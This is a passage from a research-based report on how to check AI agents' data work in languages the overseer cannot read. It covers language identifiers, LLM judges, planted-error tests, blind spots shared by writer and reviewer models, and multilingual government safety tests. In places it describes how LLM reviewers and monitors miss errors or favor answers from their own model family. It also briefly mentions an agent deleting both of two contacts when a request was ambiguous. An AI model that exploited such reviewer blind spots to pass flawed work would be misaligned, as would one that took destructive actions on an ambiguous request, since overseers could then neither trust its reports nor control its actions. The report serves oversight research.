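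Examples in the right language can still miss an error if the person choosing them doesn't know the rule being tested. Another task is to repair a Serbian sorting program that treats *lj* as a single letter only at the start of a word. The faulty program would pass a test with *ljubav* ("love") but fail one with *polovina* ("half") and *polje* ("field"), where *polje* belongs second because *lj* comes after *l* in the Serbian alphabet.

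### Language identification and text filters

An overseer who can't read Slovak might use a language identifier, a program that labels text with its language, to check that a Slovak column is still in Slovak. The best evidence on such programs comes from researchers who collect web pages to train language models. They have too many pages to read, so they rely on automated checks.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, built collections for more than 1,000 languages. They found that when a low-resource language has a close relative with much more text, the relative's pages sometimes make up over 90% of what the identifier selects. An identifier can do this even if it scores well in tests. Suppose it labels 95% of pages in the smaller language correctly, and mistakes 1% of pages in the larger one for the smaller. On a test with 1,000 pages of each, the share of correct labels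 among pages labelled as the smaller language is

950 / (950 + 10) ≈ 99%

But if the web holds 1,000 pages in the smaller language and a million in the larger, the share is

950 / (950 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

To find such contamination, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, then counted the documents in that language that contained none of them. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents had none of these words.

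Other studies find errors in the same direction. *CHALIS* (2026) tested four identifiers on pairs of closely related European languages and found that they reliably recognized the language with more text but largely failed on the other. *ConLID* (2025) found that most of the misclassified text in its analysis was labelled as a high-resource language. In *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues tested eight identifiers on web text in 109 languages and concluded that existing tests overestimate their accuracy for many languages. When they used a program to remove stray English lines from their own data, they had to exempt Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Shona, Southern Sotho and Nigerian Pidgin because it removed too many lines that really were in those languages.

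A language identifier that works well on damaged text is a poor check for damage. The programs in *CHALIS* handled missing diacritics better than most other distortions, so a column that has lost its accents may well still get the correct language label and pass the check.

Filters for text quality also need adjusting for each language. Penedo and colleagues started from rules for English, such as limits on average word length and a minimum number of common words like "the". Chinese words have fewer characters on average and German words more, so the researchers set new limits for each language from samples of its text. But for some languages the samples, particularly those from Wikipedia, contained so much English that many of the "common words" were English.

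Because Somali has no labelled examples of good and bad text, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores each document by the share of its distinct five-character sequences that also occur in longer Somali Wikipedia articles. It then drops the lowest-scoring 15% of documents, which are those scoring below about 90%. This can remove gibberish, but it can't catch a wrong letter in a name, because one wrong letter changes at most five sequences, or about 0.5% of those in a text of 1,000 characters.

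Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, examined what the FineWeb2 filters had let through in Slovak. One network of machine-generated spam sites accounted for 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the collection. Under stricter limits on language confidence and duplication, 86.6% of the spam would still have passed, compared with 52.0% of everything else. They also found Czech text labelled as Slovak. Penedo and colleagues used word lists against related languages only where measured contamination exceeded 10%, so the lists were not applied to Slovak.

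Šuppa and colleagues found these faults by having an agent explore the collection and write a reusable test for each problem. A native speaker then judged sampled documents without being told which test had selected them. The speaker's labels supported six of the seven tests. Of the documents the seventh test selected, 7% were faulty, about the same as the 8% in a random sample, so the agent had been wrong about that problem. The remaining tests run over all 26.5 million documents in under a second.

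The agent was not especially good at finding faults. When the same model was given 300 documents that the identifier had been least confident about, it produced four tests that held up. Each run of the agent produced two or three, at more than twice the cost. The study estimates how many of the selected documents are faulty, but not how many faulty documents the tests miss, so the detection rate is unknown.

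### Layered checks in a translated benchmark

The 40-task trial by Kuang and colleagues shows what several checks can do together. They adapted the tasks into Chinese in three ways and counted how many had broken references, such as a product named differently in the request and the database. They also counted the tasks in which the same actions led to different results in the two languages.

| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks with different results | Tokens used |
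|---|---|---|---|
| Each text translated separately | 20.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| With a shared list of terms | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
| With shared terms, layered checks and human review | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.35 |

In the layered checks, three models from different companies independently ran the original and the translation side by side. They checked that files kept their structure, names matched across files, the meaning was the same, and identical actions had identical effects. People then reviewed every reported fault, discarded false alarms and guided the corrections.

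The drop from eight tasks with broken references to one is unlikely to be chance. But the shared list accounts for five of the seven repairs, and the last step, from three tasks to one, could easily be luck. That step nearly doubled the number of tokens, which doesn't account for the reviewers' time. We also can't tell from the experiment how much the models contributed and how much the people did.

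Chinese is a favorable case because models have a lot of Chinese training data and qualified reviewers are easy to find. One of the four source benchmarks was also written in Chinese. In Lao or Khmer, the models might report fewer of the real faults, and reviewers might be hard to find. The shared list is most likely to carry over, since a program can enforce it without anyone judging the language, but enforcing it can make a wrong translation consistent without correcting it.

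### Fixed graders and an LLM judge

Fixed checks can cover fairly complicated work if someone writes them for the task. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) does this for 67 office tasks in ten languages. A single task may combine Korean instructions with Chinese log files and English procedures. The main score, Grade, is a weighted sum of about six checks on the finished files, such as whether a spreadsheet contains all ten orders. A related set of pass-or-fail tests covers the same files, and neither the score nor the tests use a language model.

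The paper also gives scores by language, but each language has different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison. Thirteen tasks have Korean instructions, ten have English, four have Spanish and three have German. All 28 combinations of model and harness in the paper's language table scored higher in Chinese than in English. The most likely reason is that the English tasks were harder. On one of them, about global pricing, 28 of 30 combinations scored below 0.4. In German, the highest score was 0.850, and eight combinations got exactly that, which suggests that they all lost the same points on the same task.

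Li and colleagues also had a language model rate the finished work on qualities such as accurate language and completeness. The paper names GPT-5.4 as the judge in one place and Claude Opus 4.7 in another. The judge's scores correlated with Grade at only 0.23 across 2,010 results, and at about 0.02 among results with a Grade of at least 0.5.

| | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Grade at least 0.8, judge at most 0.4 | 415 |
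| Grade at most 0.4, judge at least 0.8 | 93 |

Li and colleagues report that the 415 were concentrated in long texts, such as contract analyses, that had the required structure but that the judge rated as poorly written or incoherent. A fixed check can confirm that a report has a section on liability, but not that the section makes sense.

However, the figure of 415 is probably too high. A third of all the judge's scores, about 667, are zero. The paper lists the number of non-zero scores for 18 of the 30 combinations, which leaves only 101 zeros among their 1,206 results. The other 12 combinations must therefore have about 566 zeros among 804 results, or 70%, although several of them have high Grades. Many of those zeros are more likely to be missing scores than rejections. If so, they would also distort the correlation.

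Missing scores can't explain the 93 results that the judge approved and the fixed checks rejected. According to Li and colleagues, the judge can favor fluent work that has wrong figures or lacks the required format. The Finnish clinic could get a well-written report with the wrong number of notes.

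## What LLM reviewers catch and miss

An overseer who can't read Finnish may ask a second language model to check the first one's work. Such an LLM reviewer, which research papers call an LLM judge, can in principle find errors that no fixed check would, such as the lemma *haapa* ("aspen") in a note about a wound. It is hard to tell whether reviewers find such errors as often in Finnish as in English, because most studies measure something else.

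Some studies check whether an LLM reviewer gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. Others compare its verdicts with people's. A few plant errors in good text and count how many the reviewer finds, which is the only direct way to measure its detection rate. A reviewer can do well on the first two measures and catch nothing. One that approves everything gives the same verdict in every language and, if 95% of the work is good, agrees with people 95% of the time.

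Few studies of LLM judges look beyond English. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues (2026) searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, and found 650 papers that mention language models as judges. Of these, 49 also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of the 49 actually used a model to evaluate text. That is about 5% of the 650, but the figure is rough because nobody sorted the other 601 papers in the same way. They also found that most of the 33 rely on a single judge model and that researchers tend to trust such judges too much.

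### The same correct answer in 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) is the largest test of consistency, covering five models, five kinds of task and 25 languages. Its datasets contain the same items in several languages, for example 1,191 questions about short passages in 11 languages, each with its correct answer. The models judged whether the answer was correct or, in a separate test, graded it from 1 to 5. Because the content is the same in every language, any change in the verdict between German and Thai must be due to the language, the quality of the translation or chance.

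Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They report an average of about 0.3, but the 25 combinations of model and task in their results table average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o is the only model that averages above 0.3. Verdicts in Spanish and German matched the English ones better than verdicts in Arabic and Telugu did. Neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved agreement.

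These values make the judges look more erratic than they were. Every answer in the test is correct, so a good judge accepts nearly all of them, and two languages would then agree most of the time by chance alone. Kappa counts only the agreement beyond that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge accepts a share p of the answers, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². We can therefore calculate the observed agreement from the published figures.

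| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 has by far the lower kappa, although its verdict changed with the language much less often.

The test also contains no wrong answers, so a reviewer that always answered "correct" would get a perfect score. It measures how often a reviewer raises false alarms, but not how many errors the reviewer misses.

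### A judge that has the right answer

The LLM reviewer did much better in the multilingual agent benchmark described earlier, where it only compares an agent's messages and final reply with correct versions. To test it, Caciolai and colleagues took English runs that people had marked as passed or failed, translated them into ten languages and had the reviewer, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, grade them. On the 153 runs that the fixed checks did not decide, its kappa with the human verdicts ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Chinese.

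The paper also gives the share of runs that the judge passed in each language. Together with kappa, this is enough to separate missed failures from false alarms. Human reviewers had failed 53 of the 153 runs and passed the other 100.

| Language | Kappa | Failed runs that the judge accepted (of 53) | Good runs that it rejected (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.971 | 2 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0.971 | 1 | 1 |
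| Japanese | 0.957 | 2 | 1 |
| Italian | 0.942 | 2 | 2 |
| French | 0.928 | 2 | 3 |
| Spanish | 0.914 | 2 | 4 |
| Portuguese | 0.914 | 2 | 4 |
| Hindi | 0.901 | 1 | 6 |
| German | 0.887 | 2 | 6 |
| Indonesian | 0.887 | 2 | 6 |
| Turkish | 0.886 | 3 | 5 |

The judge caught 50 to 52 of the 53 failures (94–98%) in every language. False alarms account for almost all of the drop in kappa outside English. This is the best available evidence that a reviewer can catch errors as reliably in other languages as in English.

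The conditions were favorable, though, because the judge had a narrow question to answer and a correct version to compare with. In English, 43 of the 51 runs it marked as failed were search tasks, where much depends on whether the final answer is right. Caciolai and colleagues had also rewritten the judge's instructions. The originals contained only English examples, which could lead a judge to reject a correct message for being in another language. The new instructions may well have helped, but the researchers compared them with the old ones only on English runs, where the change made almost no difference.

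The runs are translations of English runs, so they contain the mistakes that agents make in English but none that come from working in Turkish, such as a wrong suffix. The test shows that the judge can read Turkish well enough to compare two messages, but not that it would notice damaged Turkish.

Even this judge sometimes made things up, such as a misspelling of "Dupont" in the Spanish email described earlier. In a Japanese task, it failed two runs for leaving out the currency unit and passed a third that left out the same unit. A program that compares letters would have shown whether "Dupont" was spelled correctly, so it makes little sense to have a model check exact spelling when the correct spelling is on file.

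### Scores for general quality

An overseer often has no correct version to compare against and can only ask whether the work is good. Judges perform less evenly across languages on this broader question. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compares judges in English, Spanish and Basque, a richly inflected language with much less digital text. One of its datasets, RECON, consists of answers that GPT-4o wrote to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the intended scores, where 1 is perfect.

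| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Prometheus 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Command A | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Prometheus 1, a model made for judging, nearly matches GPT-5.2 in English and is close to useless in Basque. Someone who tested both only in English would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

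On a second dataset, GPT-5.2 scored lower in Spanish (0.58) than in Basque (0.61), and highest in English (0.68). But people had scored the original English answers, and the Spanish and Basque versions were machine translations, so translation errors could account for part of the drop from English.

Training on graded examples closed much of the gap on RECON, raising the small Llama model's correlation in Basque from 0.39 to 0.73. Judges trained with scoring rules in English reached 0.73, against 0.56 for those trained with translated rules. But the gains depended on the test data being similar to the training data. On the answers that people had scored, the same kind of training made a 70B model worse in all three languages and led it to give the top score more and more often. Scoring too high is the more dangerous mistake for a reviewer because it lets more errors through.

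*Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten older models tested in seven languages. Each model followed RECON's scores best in English, German or French, and nine did worst in Telugu. The gap varied a lot between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.77 in English to 0.67 in Telugu, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.71 to 0.49.

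Giving these judges a reference answer usually made their scores less accurate. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reference answer made almost no difference in English but lowered the correlation in Telugu by 0.20. So the reference answer alone probably doesn't explain why the judge in the agent benchmark did so well. The narrow question that judge was given must matter too, since checking whether two messages have the same content is easier than deciding whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4.

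*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) found that LLM judges were about as good in Korean as in English, even though nobody had trained them to judge Korean. But it warned that they may not be good at checking facts in unfamiliar languages.

### Planted errors

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, measured detection by damaging good text. The method starts from ten good answers in each of four languages. A program damages each one in five ways: it cuts off the last sentences, shuffles the sentences, changes numbers, deletes names or adds repeated sentences at the end. The judge then sees the good and the damaged version side by side and has to choose the better one. With two degrees of damage and both orders of presentation, this makes

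10 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 200

verdicts per language. The only judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressed to run on an ordinary Apple computer.

| Language | Chose the undamaged version | Same choice in both orders | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines the first two columns and subtracts points if the judge favors one position or prefers padded text. The paper puts Swahili 23 points below Hindi, but the difference in its own table is 16 points. (Swahili's score is 23% lower than Hindi's, which is probably where the figure comes from.)

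This is weak evidence about language. Hindi leads English by about four verdicts in 200. Swahili's deficit of about 30 verdicts is harder to dismiss, but the verdicts all concern the same ten texts, and a stronger model might do much better. The damage may also differ between languages, because KC's program finds names partly by capital letters. Hindi and Arabic don't have capital letters, so the program may have deleted fewer names or the wrong words in those languages.

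The judge did well in Hindi overall, but it was worse at penalizing repeated sentences than it was in English. It preferred the version damaged this way in 10 of 40 Hindi comparisons and 3 of 40 English ones. KC also built a set of agent logs damaged with wrong arguments, missing steps and invented tool calls. Judging these would be closer to overseeing agents, but KC reports no results for them.

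Real reviewers often have no undamaged version to compare with. The experiment by Chang and colleagues is more realistic here because the judge scored one text at a time. Chang and colleagues planted changes in titles and summaries in seven languages and measured how far the score fell on a 1-to-5 scale. The table gives the average drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Language | Title with its meaning reversed | Title with a word replaced | Summary with a sentence deleted |
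|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| Urdu | 2.76 | 1.75 | 0.11 |
| Bengali | 2.53 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| French | 2.41 | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| German | 2.07 | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| Hindi | 2.03 | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| Telugu | 2.00 | 1.56 | 0.07 |

Most of the ten judges reacted most strongly in English. Chang and colleagues conclude that judges tend to be more sensitive in languages with more digital text, but Gemini's figures fit this poorly. Gemini reacted more strongly to a reversed meaning in Urdu and Bengali than in French and German. For titles, the divide is between English and all the other languages, regardless of how much digital text they have.

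The last column is more worrying for anyone who oversees agents, because deleting a whole sentence from a summary hardly changed the score in any language, including English. If an agent drops a sentence from a report, a general quality score probably won't reveal it.

A larger drop in score doesn't always mean a better reviewer, either. GPT-3.5 lowered its scores more for changed titles in Urdu than in English, but it also took off 1.1 points in Urdu when a title was merely more complicated, compared with 0.4 in English. It may just have marked down any unusual Urdu more readily.

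Detection can vary widely between languages, even for one model on one job. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) planted errors in operator manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages. Before any special training, the checking model flagged up to 74% of the errors in Latvian. At the other extreme, it flagged at most 9% and answered "Same meaning." to almost every item. One training method improved detection in almost every language. Another reduced detection of weakened obligations, where an instruction becomes less binding, by 10 to 85 points in all 24 languages. A reviewer tuned for a job therefore needs a new test for each language and each type of error.

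Models also tend to accept errors in grammar tests. *M-GATE* (2026) tested whether models could judge if sentences were correct, and most scored close to chance, even in languages they write fluently. They missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. Many of the test sentences contain mistakes that native speakers often make, so these mistakes are also common in the models' training text. Models might spot a form such as *käde*, which no Finnish speaker would write as a dictionary form, more easily than a real word in the wrong place, such as *haapa*.

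LLM reviewers have missed many errors even in English. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), a simple judge missed 41 of 74 answers with wrong numbers, even when a mention of the error in its explanation counted as a catch. In another setup, Llama 3 70B gave 2 of the 74 answers a perfect 10 and 53 a 9. Whether those 53 count as caught depends on where the overseer sets the pass mark. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

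Some evidence suggests that error detection declines less than accuracy in lower-resource languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compared how often models answered factual questions correctly with how well detectors recognized their false answers. The models' accuracy fell sharply in these languages, while the detectors' performance often fell much less. The best detectors used signals from inside the model, which an ordinary reviewer doesn't have. Even if detection were equally good in every language, a model that makes three times as many errors in Bengali as in English would still leave three times as many undetected.

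None of these studies reports how often reviewers notice a lost accent, a wrong lemma or a false count in several languages. No known study measures this for code review either, for instance by planting a faulty rule for the Turkish i in a script and asking models to find it. Detection rates for silent corruption therefore have to be guessed from the rates for errors in meaning, numbers and grammar.

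### Do the writer and the reviewer share blind spots?

A model that produces the false lemma *käde* presumably has some tendency to treat it as correct, so it may well approve *käde* in review. A model from another company may have learned from much the same web pages and so may make the same mistake. This overlap would matter more in a language with little text, where every company has to train on the same few sources. Software can also cause the writer and reviewer to miss the same error. In the Russian project where Cursor misread a dash, a reviewer using the same file-reading tool would have received the same three wrong characters as the writer.

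*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of shared errors. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. People chose the better answer in each pair, or called a tie, on five criteria, including truthfulness and naturalness. Twelve models then judged the same pairs.

The five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was wrong about the same pair 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. If their errors were independent, two judges would both be wrong in about

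0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

of cases. With the overlap, the figure is

0.38 × 0.69 ≈ 26%

so a second judge removes about half as many errors as one would expect from independent judges. Taking a majority vote among the five was slightly worse than using the best judge alone.

Using a reviewer model from another company may not help much, because judges from the same model family agreed with each other about as often as judges from different families (0.30 versus 0.29). Any blind spots they share must therefore come mostly from what all these models have in common.

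But the overlap is probably smaller than it looks. One person labeled each pair and the team then reviewed the label, so how often two annotators would have disagreed is unknown. If a label is questionable, sensible judges will all be counted as wrong. In 57% of the cases where all five judges contradicted the label, they preferred one answer and the annotator saw a tie. Such disagreements are often a matter of taste, and two reviewers who agree on taste could still differ in whether they notice a wrong number.

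The judges matched people most closely in Hindi rather than English, but the English set contains other tasks and answers from older models, so the languages are not strictly comparable. The published figures on shared errors combine all seven languages, so they can't show whether the judges share more errors in Yoruba than in English.

LLM judges can favor answers from models in their own family. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a judge with answers from its own family, and in nine the judge favored those answers by 5 to 11 points. The effect was strongest for naturalness and overall quality. Caciolai and colleagues found no such favoritism in their judge. When it graded runs by its own model, it was slightly stricter than a judge from another family in all eight languages with complete results. This fits the idea that judges show little preference when asked a narrow question.

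Caciolai and colleagues also tried having one model correct another's work, which is closer to what an overseer would want. After Google's Gemma translated the benchmark's text, a second model reviewed and edited the translation. The reviewer changed fewer than 9% of the text fields, and nearly all of its edits were stylistic, such as changes to capitalization or more idiomatic phrasing. Translation quality rose by an average of 1.0 point across ten languages (95% interval −1.0 to 3.0), which could be chance, and the extra step roughly doubled the time.

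The LLM reviewers mostly left Gemma's translations unchanged, even though evaluators had preferred a reference translation in 17–28% of comparisons, depending on the language. Whether the reviewer was an OpenAI model, a Qwen model or Gemma itself made no measurable difference.

This could be because the models share blind spots, but there are other explanations. A mistranslation, such as rendering "titles" as job titles, may look fine without the rest of the task, which a reviewer working on separate pieces of text may never see. The evaluators that measured quality were also language models, so they would have missed any improvement from fixing errors that none of these models can recognize.

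For an overseer who can't read the language, a reviewer's convincing explanation is poor evidence that its verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only a judge's explanation, without the question or the answers. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the explanation still supported it coherently: readers could tell from 87% of these explanations which wrong verdict they supported, and only 2% pointed to the correct one.

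Adding more LLM reviewers to check the first ones has the same limitation. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems in which models judge other models' judgments, concludes that extra layers have limited value because the models have similar biases and mostly check judgments for consistency rather than truth.

An LLM reviewer shares some of the agent's blind spots, but not all of them. In Metzger's experiment, an auditor from a different company than the agent found a run of 63 shifted passages in a Pāli text. That kind of error leaves many visible mismatches, whereas a single wrong lemma leaves one at most.

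To measure the overlap for silent corruption, researchers could have two models do the same data-cleaning job in several languages and collect the errors that each one really makes. Each model would then review both sets of work without knowing whose is whose, and speakers of the language would decide what counts as an error. The useful figure is

overlap = detection rate on the other model's errors − detection rate on its own errors

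A value near zero would mean a model reviews its own work as well as anyone else's. If the value is larger in Finnish or Xhosa than in English, a reviewer from another company helps more in those languages. If both detection rates are low, both models have trouble catching these errors, and switching to a reviewer from the other company won't help.

Changes to the review setup can reduce part of the problem before such a study is done. The reviewer can read the file through a different tool from the one the agent used, so that a fault in the agent's tool doesn't affect both. It can also compare the original text with the new one and answer a narrow question about each change, such as whether two names have the same spelling or whether *kädessä* belongs under *käsi*.

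## Human review and official testing outside English

A Finnish speaker would immediately notice the false lemma *käde*, and a Spanish speaker might well notice if José Núñez had lost its accents. Whether a speaker of the language reviews an agent's work depends mostly on money and on who is available. For many languages, even researchers have a model check the text instead of a person.

### Sixteen languages without a human grader

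Kuang and colleagues checked the translations in their 23-language agent benchmark by having 200 randomly chosen texts in each language graded from 1 to 5.

| Languages | Grader | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 high-resource | Two human experts per text | 4.28 |
| 8 medium-resource | GPT-5.6-Sol | 4.02 |
| 8 low-resource | GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.91 |

Because the grader changes with the language, the table can't show how much worse the translations into medium- and low-resource languages are. The human experts agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71), but their agreement doesn't show how well a model grades Khmer. Kuang and colleagues could have had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the 1,400 texts the experts had already scored, which would at least have shown how strict the model is, but they report no such comparison.

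GPT-5.6-Sol was also one of the three models that searched the translations for faults, and it judged the agents' work in three of the four source benchmarks. If it misunderstands a Lao word, it may overlook the mistranslation, give the text a good grade, and then mark an agent's answer according to the same misunderstanding. All three results would agree, so nobody would have a reason to look closer. The two other checking models and the human reviewers reduce this risk, but the paper doesn't state which languages the reviewers could read.

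The researchers may have had little choice for some languages. They consider it infeasible to read a whole translated benchmark line by line, because its texts depend on one another and many faults appear only when the tasks run. Grading the samples is a smaller job, but two experts for each of the sixteen languages would still have meant

16 × 200 × 2 = 6,400

judgements, and qualified graders for Lao or Burmese are hard to find. This explains less in the case of Korean, Hindi or Turkish, which have many millions of educated speakers.

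Other projects have recruited translators and reviewers for far more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) hired native-level translators for 109 low-resource target languages through agencies, at market rates, and forbade them to use machine translation. In *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, at least one native speaker corrected each machine-translated item. The native speakers also asked for the diacritics to be removed from the Arabic dialects, a change that a program would have flagged as damage if it treated every lost diacritic that way.

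A model's audit can also sound stricter than it is. In *Translate-R1* (2026), Claude Opus audited 2,289 translated test items and reported 98.4% "fidelity" in the lower-resource languages. Its instructions were to check whether each item was in the right language, whether the answer was plausible and in the right format, and whether the English original related to the translation. A text that had lost every accent could pass these checks.

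### What an average score hides

On the scale that Kuang and colleagues used, a 2 can mean that an error changes something the task depends on. If 5% of the texts had scored 2 and the rest had averaged 4.4, the overall average would have been

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4.4 = 4.28

which is the experts' actual figure. One text in twenty could therefore contain a serious error without the average revealing it.

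*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, shows that highly rated translations can still need correction. Experts in eight languages gave its machine translations average ratings above 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness, but still changed about 4.8% of the words on average. The share ranged from 1.0% in Spanish to 12.1% in German, where the changes included repairs to encoding and formatting.

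A different group of experts worked on each language, so some of the range in ratings probably reflects how strict each group was. The corrections are more useful than the ratings for finding silent corruption, because they show where each fault was. An overseer who hires a fluent reader should ask for corrections as well as a rating.

### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have tested models and agents in several languages, with people checking the results in each. The institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has members in nine countries and the European Union (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

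*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of chat models. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of agents.

| | Chat test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
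| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Subject | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| Models tested | 2 | 2 |
| LLM judges | 1 | 2 |

Vij and colleagues concluded that an LLM judge was promising but still needed human oversight, especially for subtle harms. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same case again.

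In the agent test, the better judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, passing runs that a person would have failed, but both were stricter in Mandarin. The weaker judge's developer says it supports only English, so its results are little evidence of what a well-chosen reviewer could do.

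Many of the disagreements were about what counts as safe. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed the run for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. The test can't show whether disagreement about a missing accent would be much rarer or much more common.

The testing also could not have revealed most of the faults that users of coding agents report. The tools only simulated actions such as sending money or reading a file, so the tests would not have exposed a harness that saves Chinese text in the wrong encoding. Annotators judged at least 95% of the agents' output comprehensible in every language, but comprehensible text can still be corrupted, as when "José Núñez" loses its diacritics and becomes "Jose Nunez".

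One group of tasks comes close to testing for silent corruption. The user makes a harmless but incomplete request, such as asking the agent to send something to a person who shares a name with another contact. The agent passes if it asks which one the user means. The same kind of ambiguity led an agent to delete both American contacts in the benchmark described earlier.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each model ran only once per language, and with 156 tasks, a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks. Inconsistent translation also broke some of the tools. Seah and colleagues say in one place that annotators had the judges' verdicts for reference, and in another that the verdicts were on a separate sheet to avoid influencing anyone. If some annotators looked at the verdicts, the true disagreement between annotators and judges is probably higher than reported.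 The results are also fairly old, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) first appeared in July 2025.

### What developers and the law ask for

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that multilingual testing remains limited and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. It also cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, which recognize the need for tests in under-represented languages.

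The brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, but much of its advice would also suit data cleaning. It recommends reporting results separately for each language and validating an LLM judge in each language before relying on it. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately to find out which one causes a failure. Testing only the model would not have found Cursor's encoding bugs, for example.

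Developers publish some results of this kind, such as the Alibaba benchmark from Kuang and colleagues, but a research paper doesn't show that a company runs such tests before each release.

EU data protection law, which the Brussels court applied to a misspelled name, requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, but it doesn't require them to test an agent in any particular language.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring tests. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the systems will operate, as far as their purpose requires. The article doesn't mention language, but a tool for screening Finnish applications would presumably need Finnish test data. An agent that cleans a shop's customer file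 would normally fall outside the high-risk class.

### Small Wikipedias

Errors can survive on Wikipedia when software produces text faster than fluent readers can check it. In most such cases, people rather than agents used translation tools and published the output. The cases are therefore evidence of how errors survive, but we can learn little from them about how often agents make errors.

The clearest case is Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to the decision, reposted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had frequently produced nonsense, which one administrator with academic expertise in the language had to find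 and delete.

Every article was public and open to correction by anyone, but hardly anyone who read Greenlandic was checking them. An agent's output in a private customer file has even fewer potential readers.

Swahili has far more speakers, but its Wikipedia also depends heavily on software. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined 106 Swahili articles and found signs that bots or Wikipedia's translation tool had produced 44 of them (41.5%). In most European editions, the share was 7% or less. These figures are approximate because the study identified bots by their usernames, and they indicate how much text may need checking, not how much is wrong.

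Larger communities can organize human review. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how Korean Wikipedia handled articles from WikiVault, a translation tool built on a language model. Editors created a category for unreviewed translations and formed a team to work through the backlog. But one editor described publishing articles first and planning to review them later. Another saw little need for extensive review because the tool's translations were hard to distinguish from the editor's own.

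The Korean category would be easy to copy in a data-cleaning job. The agent's output could include a column showing which rows a fluent person has checked, so nobody mistakes an unread row for an approved one.

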